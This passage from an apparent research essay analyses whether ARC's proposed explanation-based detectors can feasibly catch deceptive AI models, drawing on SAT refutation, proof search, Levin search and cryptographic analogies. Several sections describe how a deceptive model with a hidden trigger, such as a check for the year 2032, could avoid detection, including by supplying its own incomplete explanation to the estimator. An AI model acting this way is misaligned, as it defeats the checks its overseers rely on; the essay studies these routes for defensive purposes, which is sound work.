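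Checking all this is quick. To find the witness, Feige and colleagues list every possible group, which takes time 2^O(n^0.2 log n). They knew of no substantially faster way to find even one group. For a formula with a million variables, ignoring constant factors, witnesses exist once there are about 250 million clauses, and the fast algorithms start working at about a billion. At 250 million clauses, a group has about 16 clauses, so there are roughly 10¹²¹ possible groups to list.

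The gap remains twenty years later. Tzameret (2013), in *Sparser Random 3-SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem*, called it, to a certain extent, the frontier open problem in the field, and identified the collection of groups as the part nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, still put the limit of known polynomial-time methods at about n^1.5 clauses, though they discuss strong refutation, which must also show that no assignment comes close to satisfying all the clauses. Yu (2026), in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, notes a conjecture that no efficient method of strong refutation exists below that limit.

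The true gap may be far wider. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to argue that witnesses of this kind exist above 19 clauses per variable, but would probably be very hard to construct. With a million variables, that would be 19 million clauses, whereas the fast algorithms need about a billion.

Conjectures that a search is hard can turn out to be false, however. Chan and Xu gave a polynomial-time algorithm for refuting instances of a quantum version of 3-SAT with only a constant number of constraints per variable. The algorithm disproved the quantum counterpart of a well-known hypothesis that refuting such sparse random formulas is hard.

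The parallel with ARC's conjecture is inexact. Unsatisfiability is unsurprising at these densities, since nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable and nearly all have a witness, whereas ARC's verifier V has to reject 99% of random circuits. Still, Feige and colleagues proved that short, checkable witnesses almost always exist, which nobody has done for neural networks, and even their proof hasn't led to a fast way to find them.

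### Searching for short proofs

A search might be easier if it were allowed more time for longer explanations. Researchers in proof complexity have asked whether this is true for Resolution, a simple proof system that underlies most modern programs for solving satisfiability problems.

Resolution's main rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not-x". For example, given the four clauses "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or z" and "not-x or not-z", the first pair yields x and the second pair yields not-x. Together these yield the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so the four clauses are contradictory. Every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation of this kind, which can be checked step by step, although the shortest one may be exponentially long.

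Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm running in time polynomial in the size of a formula and the length of its shortest refutation can always find a refutation that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest one.

Their proof turns a proof-finder into a satisfiability solver. Given a formula F, they build a formula G that encodes the statement "F has a Resolution refutation of length s". If F is satisfiable, this statement is false and G has a short refutation. It uses an assignment that satisfies F and finds a true literal in each line of the supposed refutation of F. The last line is the empty clause, which has no literals, so the supposed refutation fails. If F is unsatisfiable, refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of length s, and such proofs tend to be very long. Atserias and Müller could not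 show this for the most natural version of G, so they showed it for a harder version.

If r is the size of G, the shortest refutation of G has length close to r when F is satisfiable and at least about 2^√r when F is unsatisfiable. Taking these formulas at face value, for r = 10,000 that is about 10,000 lines against 10³⁰. Someone with a proof-finder that reliably found short refutations could therefore determine whether F is satisfiable by running it on G for a polynomial amount of time and checking whether it produced a refutation.

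All of this depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Atserias and Müller also prove stronger versions of their theorem, which rule out somewhat slower proof-finders. The strongest version assumes that some NP problems take longer than 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute this assumption. However, an earlier hardness result that Atserias and Müller cite, by Mertz and colleagues, assumed ETH, so its premise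 is now false.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Atserias and Müller's result does not imply that finding explanations is also NP-hard. Their argument relies on formulas that have no short refutation. The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, guarantees a short π for every circuit with property P, so the argument would not apply.

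If explanations are guaranteed to exist, finding them is unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose it were NP-hard for circuits with P. Then a fast method could turn any formula into circuits with P whose explanations revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. V could check each explanation, so for every unsatisfiable formula the explanations would together form a short certificate of unsatisfiability. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Factoring is unlikely to be NP-hard for the same reason. If finding explanations for circuits with P is hard, the evidence will probably have to resemble the evidence about factoring, which is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and none has published one.

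Switching to a different proof system might avoid this difficulty. Even if nobody can find Resolution proofs efficiently, another system could have an equivalent of each one that is at most polynomially longer and easy to find. Atserias and Müller's theorem does not rule this out, and Tzameret considers whether such a system exists to be the more natural question for anyone who wants to search for proofs. ARC can similarly choose a different V, and a verifier that accepted longer explanations in a more convenient form might make the search much easier.

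### Levin's universal search

For problems with a fast verifier, the best possible search algorithm is, in a sense, already known. Leonid Levin described it in the same paper where he presented NP-completeness, which he discovered independently of Stephen Cook.

The idea is to run every possible program at once. A program l bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. The search checks whatever the programs produce and stops at the first output that passes. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, which describes this version, points out that it is therefore effective only if checking is fast. If some program of length l would find a solution and check it in t steps, the search succeeds within about 2^l × t steps, a bound that *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes to Levin's original paper.

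The program's length l does not depend on the problem instance, so theorists treat 2^l as a constant and consider Levin's search as fast as the best possible finder, up to a constant factor. This seems to solve a problem with the findable version of ARC's sampling conjecture, which asserts that an explainer E exists, though someone still has to write it. Given a fast verifier for E's output, Levin's search could replace E without anyone knowing what E was.

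The constant makes Levin's search useless in practice. Suppose the shortest good finder is a program of 1,000 bytes, perhaps thirty short lines of code. That is 8,000 bits, so the slowdown is a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. If the finder itself took one second, the search could take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ years. In 10³⁰ steps, the search could exploit a finder that took ten billion steps only if the finder's program was at most 66 bits long, about eight characters.

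Even so, it would be a huge improvement on trying every string. For the trillion-parameter explanation that ARC hopes for, the number of candidate strings has nearly five trillion digits, while 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ has only 2,409. A short recipe for finding an explanation can be far easier to find than the explanation itself and still be too hard to find in practice.

Levin (2022) acknowledges in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the usual notion of an optimal search "ignores constant factors completely". He thinks people must have some efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in. Marcus Hutter found an algorithm that reduces the multiplicative constant to barely above 1. But it must also search through proofs, which adds a fixed delay, and *The New AI* warns that this delay may also be huge.

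The new algorithms for 3-SAT are a recent example. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the guaranteed speed of Anthropic's algorithm beats that of the best older methods. For counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover was at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be impractical. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* considers a hypothetical factoring algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps for an n-bit number. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, breaking one RSA-2048 key would take about 41 million years.

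Levin's search has two more limitations as a way to detect deception. If the explanation is for ARC's estimator G, which need not check it, the search has no test for when to stop. Even with a verifier, the search cannot show that no explanation exists. If it has found nothing after a year, the developers don't know whether the finder is a few bits longer than they hoped or doesn't exist.

### Programs that nobody can write down

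Levin's search covers every possible program, including those with the answer stored inside them. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) examines a puzzle that such programs create in cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function produces an output of fixed length, say n bits, however long the input is. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same output. There are 2ⁿ possible outputs and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, counting the empty one, so at least two of those strings must collide. For the widely used function SHA-512, some two strings of at most 64 bytes each must therefore collide. A short, fast program that prints such a pair exists, but nobody can write it because nobody knows which strings they are.

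For every fixed hash function, some efficient program finds a collision, because a program can simply print a colliding pair stored in its code. When cryptographers say they would like to assume that no such program exists, they mean that no human being knows one, as Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* puts it, and human ignorance is hard to express in mathematics. The traditional solution is to pick a function at random from a large family, so that no single stored pair works for all of them. But Rogaway points out that there is no sign that the designers of real functions such as SHA-1 picked them at random from any family.

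Rogaway's solution is to state the theorems differently. For a protocol whose security depends on a hash function, the traditional theorem is that if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists. For a fixed hash function this is true but worthless, because the collision-finder exists whether or not there is an attack. The constructive version supplies an explicit recipe that anyone who has an attack can use to turn it into a collision-finder. In the strongest version, the recipe works even if the attack is a sealed device that its owner doesn't understand. Rabin's argument about his cipher is of this kind, since the greatest-common-divisor trick turns any machine that breaks the cipher into a factoring machine.

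A guarantee about deception would need the same care. A theorem that only concluded "there is a fast program that explains this model" would be as empty as the traditional one about collision-finders, because the program could have the explanation stored inside it. The opposite problem arises if the guarantee assumes that algorithm A can explain every model in some broad class. Some contrived model that nobody will ever build could easily make this assumption false, and a reduction that only contradicted it would then be worthless. A constructive reduction would still be useful, because it would turn any training run that produced an undetected deceptive model into a specific model that A failed to explain. The guarantee could then rest on people's inability to produce such a model, much as trust in SHA-512 rests on their inability to produce a collision.

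Someone who finds a collision can recognise it at once, but developers might already have a model that refutes their assumption and not find out until it misbehaves.

### Trained models are not typical hard instances

None of these results directly concerns models produced by training. Atserias and Müller's theorem is about the worst case. Their hard formulas encode statements about other formulas' refutations and would rarely come up by accident. Programs based on Resolution regularly solve large formulas that arise in industry, even though no efficient method can work on all formulas unless P = NP.

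The 3-SAT results apply to typical instances from a distribution in which every clause is independent of the others. Training instead produces a network through a long series of small changes, most of which improve performance. This could leave structure that is far easier to find than a set of 16 clauses scattered among 250 million. Developers also have the training run, which might spare them a hard search, just as the recipient in Rabin's cipher never has to factor N because they chose the primes before multiplying them.

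But even if most trained models turn out to be easy to explain, we can't assume that a particular one will be, either. Most numbers are easy to factor at least partly, since about 73% of them are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. RSA keys are hard to factor because people choose them to be, and scrambled programs are probably hard to understand for the same reason. A deceptive model is more likely than most to be hard to explain, because that helps it avoid detection, and developers who discard the models they catch will keep the ones their methods can't explain.

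## How expensive may the search for an explanation be?

The most direct repair is to assume that finding an explanation takes a feasible amount of computation. In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano proposed that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour should take no more computation than finding and running the model itself. If so, developers with enough computation to train a model also have enough to explain it. A deceptive model that nobody could explain within that limit would contradict the assumption.

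### Searching for the model and the explanation together

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Suppose the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output, and an explanation of this correlation also takes at most 175 billion parameters. An explanation near that limit would be too long for anyone to read. But the developers found the model by searching a space of that size, so perhaps they can find the explanation the same way, depending on the search method.

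The easiest case is exhaustive search, in which the developers try every possible model until one performs well. There are 2^k models of k bits. If the explanation also has k bits, there are 2^k possible explanations, and searching them takes no longer than searching the models, provided that checking an explanation takes no longer than testing a model. The limit on size has to be strict, because if a 1,000-bit model needed a 1,100-bit explanation, the second search would take about 10³⁰ times as long as the first.

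Local search is a little closer to real training. The developers start with some model, try small random changes, and keep the ones that improve it. If a helpful change takes 20 bits to specify, they will find one after about a million tries. They start with a good explanation of the current model, and after each change they keep, they try random adjustments to the explanation until it fits the new model. If the right adjustment also takes 20 bits to specify, finding it takes about as many tries as finding the change to the model. If it takes 40 bits, they need about a trillion tries.

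So a small change to the model must never require a large change to the explanation. This is a stronger condition than a limit on the explanation's total size. For example, an explanation of one behaviour might ignore the part of the model that infers the current year. If a small change to the weights makes that behaviour depend on the year, the explanation has to add a description of that whole part at once. It could avoid this large change only by describing that part from the start, before the behaviour depended on it.

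Real networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss and adjusts all the parameters together. This involves no guessing, so there is no number of tries to compare. For gradient descent to find explanations too, they would need their own loss that falls gradually as the explanation improves, and such a loss may not exist even if the model has one. Christiano only hopes that the argument extends to gradient descent, though he finds this very plausible if it works for local search.

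### The glider problem

Christiano himself pointed out that explanations are not always smaller than models. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Writing down the rules takes about 200 bits.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who can see only two cells of a Game of Life grid, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each cell is alive on 0.1% of time steps. If the cells were independent, the scientists would see A alive and then B alive 100 steps later on 0.0001% of time steps, but they see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the readings. It fills a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, and applies the Game of Life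 rules for 1,000 steps.

A first attempt to explain the excess treats every cell as independent and calculates the share that is alive, which falls from 10% to about 5% and then to about 0.75%. Nothing in this calculation connects A with B, so it predicts no excess. A better explanation involves the glider, an arrangement of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, and so covers the distance from A to B in exactly 100 steps. The probability that the random starting grid contains a glider at any given place is about 0.004%. If most gliders travel unobstructed, the pattern should occur at about that rate, which is 40 times the rate expected from coincidence but less than half the rate the scientists observe.

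A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits can describe its shape, far fewer than the rules require. But Life has much larger patterns, and some correlation might be explainable only by one particular arrangement of 250 cells. An explanation can be longer than the rules by any amount, so searching for it may be infeasible even when searching for the rules is feasible.

The fix is to count the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only because the grid is big enough for them to appear by chance, about once in every 25,000 cells. A search that simulates random patches of cells will find a glider after roughly the same number of cells, so it needs no more computation than the model's simulation.

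The same reasoning applies to bigger patterns. With one cell in ten alive, a typical arrangement of 250 cells has about a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of appearing at a given place. In a grid of ordinary size it would never appear at random, so it would cause no correlation to explain. If it appeared often, either because the grid was huge or the pattern tended to grow from simpler ones, a search as large as the simulation would find it too.

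### A near-counterexample from prime numbers

In 2022 Christiano called the cost bound plausible. He said that ARC had found no clear counterexample, but also had no strong argument that the bound holds in the worst case. He linked it to another conjecture, that developers can efficiently find a program that separates good actions from bad ones. For example, the program might tell whether an action keeps people safe or tampers with the cameras to make them look safe. If developers can't find such a program, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a model to report whether people are safe. If the cost bound fails, there might therefore be a problem for alignment in general. ARC's approach would then be no worse than its rivals, but this is not evidence that the bound holds.

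The hardest case Christiano could find for this second conjecture involves Fermat's test for primes. If n is prime, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, whatever whole number a is. Most composite numbers fail this test for a random a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. So a number can pass because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors.

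Suppose an AI has learned no better test for primes than Fermat's. If it searches for a prime with some property that is rare among primes but common among composites, it may well return a Carmichael number, and nothing inside the AI represents the difference between that number and a prime. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions after which people look safe could choose one that tampers with the cameras.

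Mathematicians now have fast tests that correctly identify Carmichael numbers as composite, so this is not a real counterexample. But they found these tests only in the 1970s, centuries after Fermat's test, and Christiano knew of no automatic way to derive them from it. The better tests are also somewhat more complicated, so a search that easily found Fermat's test could still miss them. Christiano guessed about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" was both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

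### Why a slightly worse bound would be useless

A polynomial bound on the search would not be enough, because for training runs the power matters enormously. Suppose that training takes 10²⁶ operations and that explaining the result takes that number raised to some power:

| Power | Operations needed to explain the model | Multiple of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1.05 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 20 |
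| 1.1 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 400 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 160,000 |
| 2 | 10⁵² | 10²⁶ |

At a power of 1, finding the explanation costs as much as training the model, so developers pay double. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small price for avoiding catastrophe. At a power of 1.2, explaining a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. ARC's formal version of the assumption pairs each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm, which may take a constant multiple of the training time. A constant of 2 would be harmless, but almost no one could afford a constant of 1,000.

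Tests on small networks could easily miss the problem. Suppose a method needs 10¹⁵ operations to explain a network that was trained with 10¹⁵ operations. If the compute it needs grows as the 1.2th power of training compute, explaining a network trained with 10²⁶ operations will take about 160 times as much compute as training it. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

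A reader there called the plan a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with that question. Even a proof that P = NP might not help, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and an algorithm whose running time was the cube of the number of bits would need about 4 × 10³⁹ operations. ARC needs a much faster algorithm, but it only has to work for models that training can produce.

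### Apples and the Moon

Christiano's bound covers structure that training builds into the model and structure that emerges when the model runs. But a model also learns facts from its training data, and neither training nor running the model computes what caused those facts in the world. David Matolcsi's 2025 critique of ARC's agenda focuses on this gap.

GPT-2, an early language model, tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama". A complete explanation would have to include the 2008 election and everything that led to it. An explainer shouldn't attempt this, and should just accept that the second word usually follows the first. But it can't accept every regularity this way. "The model behaves nicely whenever it is prompted to" is also a regularity, and an explainer that accepted it without investigating it would miss the deception it was looking for.

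So the explainer has to stop somewhere in between, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say where. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity is responsible for both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A loss function that rewards good explanations would therefore push the explainer to rediscover Newton's theory, even though the model never learned it. This could take arbitrarily more computation than training did, so the explainer might use all its compute on physics without ever getting to the deception.

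Restricting the explainer to the model's own thinking would not solve this. People have many psychological quirks whose causes they don't know, and Matolcsi expects AI systems to have them as well. Restricting it to what the model knows might work, but only if "knows" has a clear meaning. At the time, ARC was studying small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network knows. Another idea was to start from a catastrophe detector and trace backwards to the parts of the model that affect the detector's output, but ARC had no plan for how to do this.

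One defence of the agenda was that training already solves a problem of this kind. Nobody specifies that a model should memorise "Barack Obama" but treat falling apples and falling pears as instances of one rule. Gradient descent divides up the model's limited capacity just by reducing the loss, and the right loss for explanations might do the same.

Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent devotes capacity to whatever improves performance, while the explainer has to explain scheming even where it doesn't affect performance. The explainer must also leave out countless other details that don't affect performance. Matolcsi could not see what would lead it to pick out the scheming from among them, since a preference for simple explanations won't.

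### Christiano's reply

Christiano's 2026 answer relies on ARC's new plan, in which π covers the learned structure and the estimator handles unstructured detail. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m, one for each computing budget m, that capture more detail as m grows. The explainer therefore no longer has to choose which details to focus on.

Take again a function that depends only on its first ten bits, and suppose it outputs 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. A fair coin could easily give 49% instead of 50%, so the difference needs no explanation. π specifies only that the first ten bits matter, and G_m checks each case. If m allows only 512 runs, G_m checks half of the cases and assumes an even split for the rest, which the Alignment Research Center expects to be slightly better than random sampling.

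ARC used to think that an explainer might accept some logical facts without explanation, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" in chess. Christiano found this worrying, because an explainer that could accept the value of a queen might also accept that the model tells the truth. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, the estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen would hurt a particular chess program's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than playing out a series of games would.

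The example of apples and the Moon is different because it involves facts about the data. Under the new plan, the explainer learns such facts the same way the model does, by getting better at prediction, and then takes them as given when it explains the model's behaviour. If the model uses the two facts separately, its behaviour follows from them, and the explainer does not need a theory of gravity. Christiano also argues that the explainer would not learn "this model always behaves nicely" as a fact about the data, because that claim is roughly as complicated as the model itself and learning favours simpler facts.

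This is a good answer to the example, but much of it remains unproved. Nobody has defined the boundary between learned structure and unstructured detail. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this part of the agenda as full of half-baked thoughts. ARC's best guess is that π should be some form of compressed description of the network, but it admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

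Christiano also expects π to help with typical questions about the network, and says that a very specific question that takes n bits to pose might need another n bits of advice. ARC's formal statement likewise requires accuracy only on average over randomly chosen questions. Whether a model would betray its developers under some rare condition is not a typical question. An explanation that left out the trigger could still answer nearly all other questions accurately, so the detector would depend on π containing everything the model had learned.

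The problem of dividing up effort returns, as Christiano accepts, when the explainer chooses which facts about the data to learn. He hopes that learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss will capture everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC has not tested this but plans to once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Most importantly, the reply describes what π should contain but not how long it takes to find. The explainer now has to capture all of the learned structure using about as much compute as training. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty into its earlier steps.

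### Can the history of mathematics tell us the cost?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than 50-50 odds to the bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He calls this bet "much riskier" than the bet that explanations exist, which he thinks is very likely to succeed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. This figure is lower partly because those goals also include handling real-world data and answering questions that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while his own estimate was about zero.

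Christiano's main evidence that the search might be manageable comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can also find explanations for them, once somebody works out how to set up the search. He also gives examples of computational surprises, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when somebody expected 1%. He writes that people have eventually understood what was going on in essentially every such case.

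That mathematicians eventually find explanations is good evidence that explanations exist, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to find them. Christian Goldbach stated his conjecture in a letter in 1742, and more than a century passed before mathematicians had a quantitative argument for why it should be true. Fermat's test is an even less encouraging precedent, because mathematicians understood why primes pass it long before they had a fast way to exclude the Carmichael numbers. A deception detector needs a fast way to make that kind of distinction, because it has to separate two causes of the same good behaviour.

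The record is also selective, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they think they can solve, and textbooks mostly cover the ones they did solve. The Hadamard conjecture is still unsolved and has no known simple explanation. Each new explanation also draws on centuries of earlier theory, which nobody counts as part of the effort of finding it. An explainer for a neural network would have to develop its concepts within its own budget, unless it could reuse what it had learned from other models.

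Even a complete and unbiased record would probably cover too small a range of effort. Suppose the effort needed to explain a phenomenon grows as the 1.2th power of the effort needed to find it. The ratio of explaining effort to finding effort would then be only four times as high for a discovery that took ten thousand hours as for one that took ten. Mathematical problems vary so much in difficulty that no historian would notice the increase. Yet the same power would make explanation infeasible for a large training run.

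The comparison has some merit, because mathematicians use much the same skills to find patterns as to explain them, and ARC hopes to use gradient descent for both. If the two tasks are that similar, the work they require could grow together. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months. To measure this growth, ARC would need to explain networks of very different sizes, and it can't yet fully explain even the simplest ones.

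## What changes if the explanation is supplied as advice?

Another way to repair the argument is to count only the computation that uses the explanation π, not the computation needed to find it. The explanation is then supplied from outside, as a string that theorists call advice. A conjecture about advice is easier to defend than one about search because its defenders don't have to say where the string comes from, but developers who want to use the explanation still need a way to obtain it.

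### One string for everyone, or one for each model

In complexity theory, advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so one string has to serve every input of that length. The Miller–Rabin test for primes, for example, checks a number against a chosen base, and a composite number passes for at most a quarter of bases. With 33 random bases, a composite has at most a 4⁻³³ chance of passing every time. There are fewer than 2⁶⁴ composites of up to 64 bits, so on average fewer than one passes every time, and some list of 33 bases must detect them all. Researchers later found that the twelve primes up to 37 are enough, and anyone can now use that list on any 64-bit number without repeating their work.

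A prime factor is also a helpful string, but it helps only with the numbers it divides, so a new number usually needs a different factor. Complexity theorists would normally call such a string a witness.

The π in the no-coincidence conjecture is a witness in this sense, because it can differ from circuit to circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* treats the circuits that V accepts with some π as a set in NP. If one string worked for all circuits of a given size, V could include it and, without other help, quickly separate every circuit with P from nearly all random ones. Anyone who could disguise a circuit with P as a random circuit would defeat this test, but a π specific to that circuit can reveal the disguise.

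The work needed to find the advice depends greatly on whether one string can serve every model of a given architecture. If it can, developers could spend years finding it and then share it. A string that explains only one model may be useless for the next, and may no longer fit the same model after more training.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture about estimators, the matching sampling principle, also gives each model its own advice. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and parameters θ, with the catastrophe detector attached so that each input x produces a single number. The Alignment Research Center's first version of the principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is a π of length |π| ≤ O(|θ|) for which, at every tolerance ε > 0:

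- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

Here E and Var are the average and variance over random inputs, and O(|θ|) means at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The limits on G's running time and error come from sampling. Running the model on m random inputs takes m times as long as running it once, and the average of the outputs has an expected squared error of Var/m. Setting m = 1/ε² gives both limits. At ε = 0.01, G can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs of the model and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples.

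For example, π can help estimate the probability that the small circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on random input bits. An estimator that treats the two halves as independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both halves, and π could include this fact. In a large network, an estimator may not have time to track how every pair of internal values varies together, and π could list the pairs that matter.

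The order of the clauses matters too. G comes before θ, so one estimator has to handle every network of the architecture. π comes before ε, so the same explanation has to work for every computing budget.

ARC has two reasons for the length limit. It hopes to learn π alongside θ, so working with π should be about as fast as working with θ. It also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its description. The Game of Life seems to conflict with this, since patterns far longer than its rules can matter. The principle could still hold if G discovered those patterns while running, since it has enough time to simulate the grid many times.

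### When the advice contains the answer

ARC itself points out a serious defect in this first version, which is that π can contain the answer. If a model causes a catastrophe on 0.3% of inputs, π can be the number 0.003 and G can print it, so the string is short, the program is fast and the error is zero. Only the requirement that G be mechanistic could rule this out, but "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

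ARC's repair is to ask many questions. The network now takes a context c as well as an input x, and π has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random. G must estimate the average output for that c, and the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A table of answers no longer fits in π if the contexts are long enough. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, π is the same size, and each answer takes as much space as one parameter. Then π has room for a trillion answers, enough for every 39-bit context. But there are about 10³⁰ contexts of 100 bits, so a table could cover only about one in 10¹⁸ of them. Since the principle covers all architectures, including those with long contexts, G needs something better than a table.

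ARC can't require G to be accurate for every context c, because c might itself be a program whose structure π doesn't describe. It requires accuracy only on average over c, which guarantees little about any particular context. If c has 100 bits and the outputs are split about evenly between 0 and 1, G can be completely wrong about one chosen context and still meet the condition until its budget reaches roughly 3 × 10²⁹ runs.

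In the reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano would allow extra advice for very specific questions, but this brings back the original defect. A question that takes a thousand bits to specify would come with a thousand bits of advice, which is easily enough to state "the probability is 10⁻¹⁸". The random contexts are good evidence that π captures the model's general structure, but they don't test the extra bits, and a question about betrayal would probably need those bits.

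### Does the advice have to be checkable?

The Alignment Research Center thinks it is acceptable that G does not have to check π. Its main argument is about weights that somebody selected for being unlucky.

Suppose θ is 1,000 bits long and each of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings gives an unrelated random function, which assigns 0 or 1 by coin flip to each of about a billion inputs. For a typical setting, the average output is within a few hundred-thousandths of 0.5. But if someone has searched all the settings and picked the one with the highest average, the usual statistics of extremes put that average about 37 standard deviations above 0.5, at 0.50057.

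This function has no structure to explain. A mechanistic estimator assumes that unchecked inputs split evenly, so checking ten million inputs corrects only about 1% of the discrepancy and leaves an error of 0.00056. Ten million random samples would typically give an error of only 0.00016. To compete with sampling, G needs advice that the function is unlucky, and the only way to confirm that advice is to run the function on a large share of its inputs. A supplier who watched the search could know that the advice was true and still have no short proof of it.

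ARC concedes that this fits poorly with its view that π should describe structure and leave out randomness. Under its refined rule, π should leave out accidental luck but include luck that came from selecting θ.

The alternative is to give G more time. If advice had to be checkable, ARC would multiply the time limit by |θ|, to O(|θ| Time(M_θ)/ε²). In the example, a factor of 1,000 would turn ten million runs into ten billion, more than enough to try every input. For a model with a trillion parameters, the factor is 10¹², so an estimate that would have taken 10,000 runs takes 10¹⁶. At two operations per parameter per run, that is 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 200 times as many as in a 10²⁶-operation training run. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to do this much computation in practice.

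The full factor may be larger than this kind of luck requires. It allows for a search through every possible setting of θ, which no real training run could do. Trial and error with 10²⁶ operations could test at most 10²⁶ candidates, so by the same arithmetic a factor of about a hundred would be enough. But gradient descent selects weights far more efficiently than trial and error, so checking the advice for a real network could still require a much larger factor.

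### Advice from the model under examination

ARC's case for unchecked advice is strongest when the advice comes from an algorithm that the developers wrote, with a proof that its explanations are accurate on average over training runs. Checking each explanation would then add little. Where the explanation π has no stated source, ARC argues that if π may describe the weights as the result of a brute-force search for unlucky ones, it may equally describe them as chosen by an omniscient oracle. This is reasonable if the claim is only that a good π exists, but it gives no reason to trust a particular π from a supplier with its own aims.

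AI models could plausibly supply the explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to speed this up. He also expects methods for monitoring AI to fail at some point, when people relying on untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

The worst case is that the model under examination writes its own π. The principle guarantees that some π makes G accurate, but it doesn't limit what G does with any other string. Without lying, a deceptive model could omit the check for the year 2032 from an otherwise accurate description of itself, and G's estimate could then be far too low.

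Developers could test π by comparing G's answers with ordinary sampling on random contexts, which would expose a careless supplier. But if π were wrong about only one context in a billion, it would still have a 99.9% chance of passing a million of these tests.

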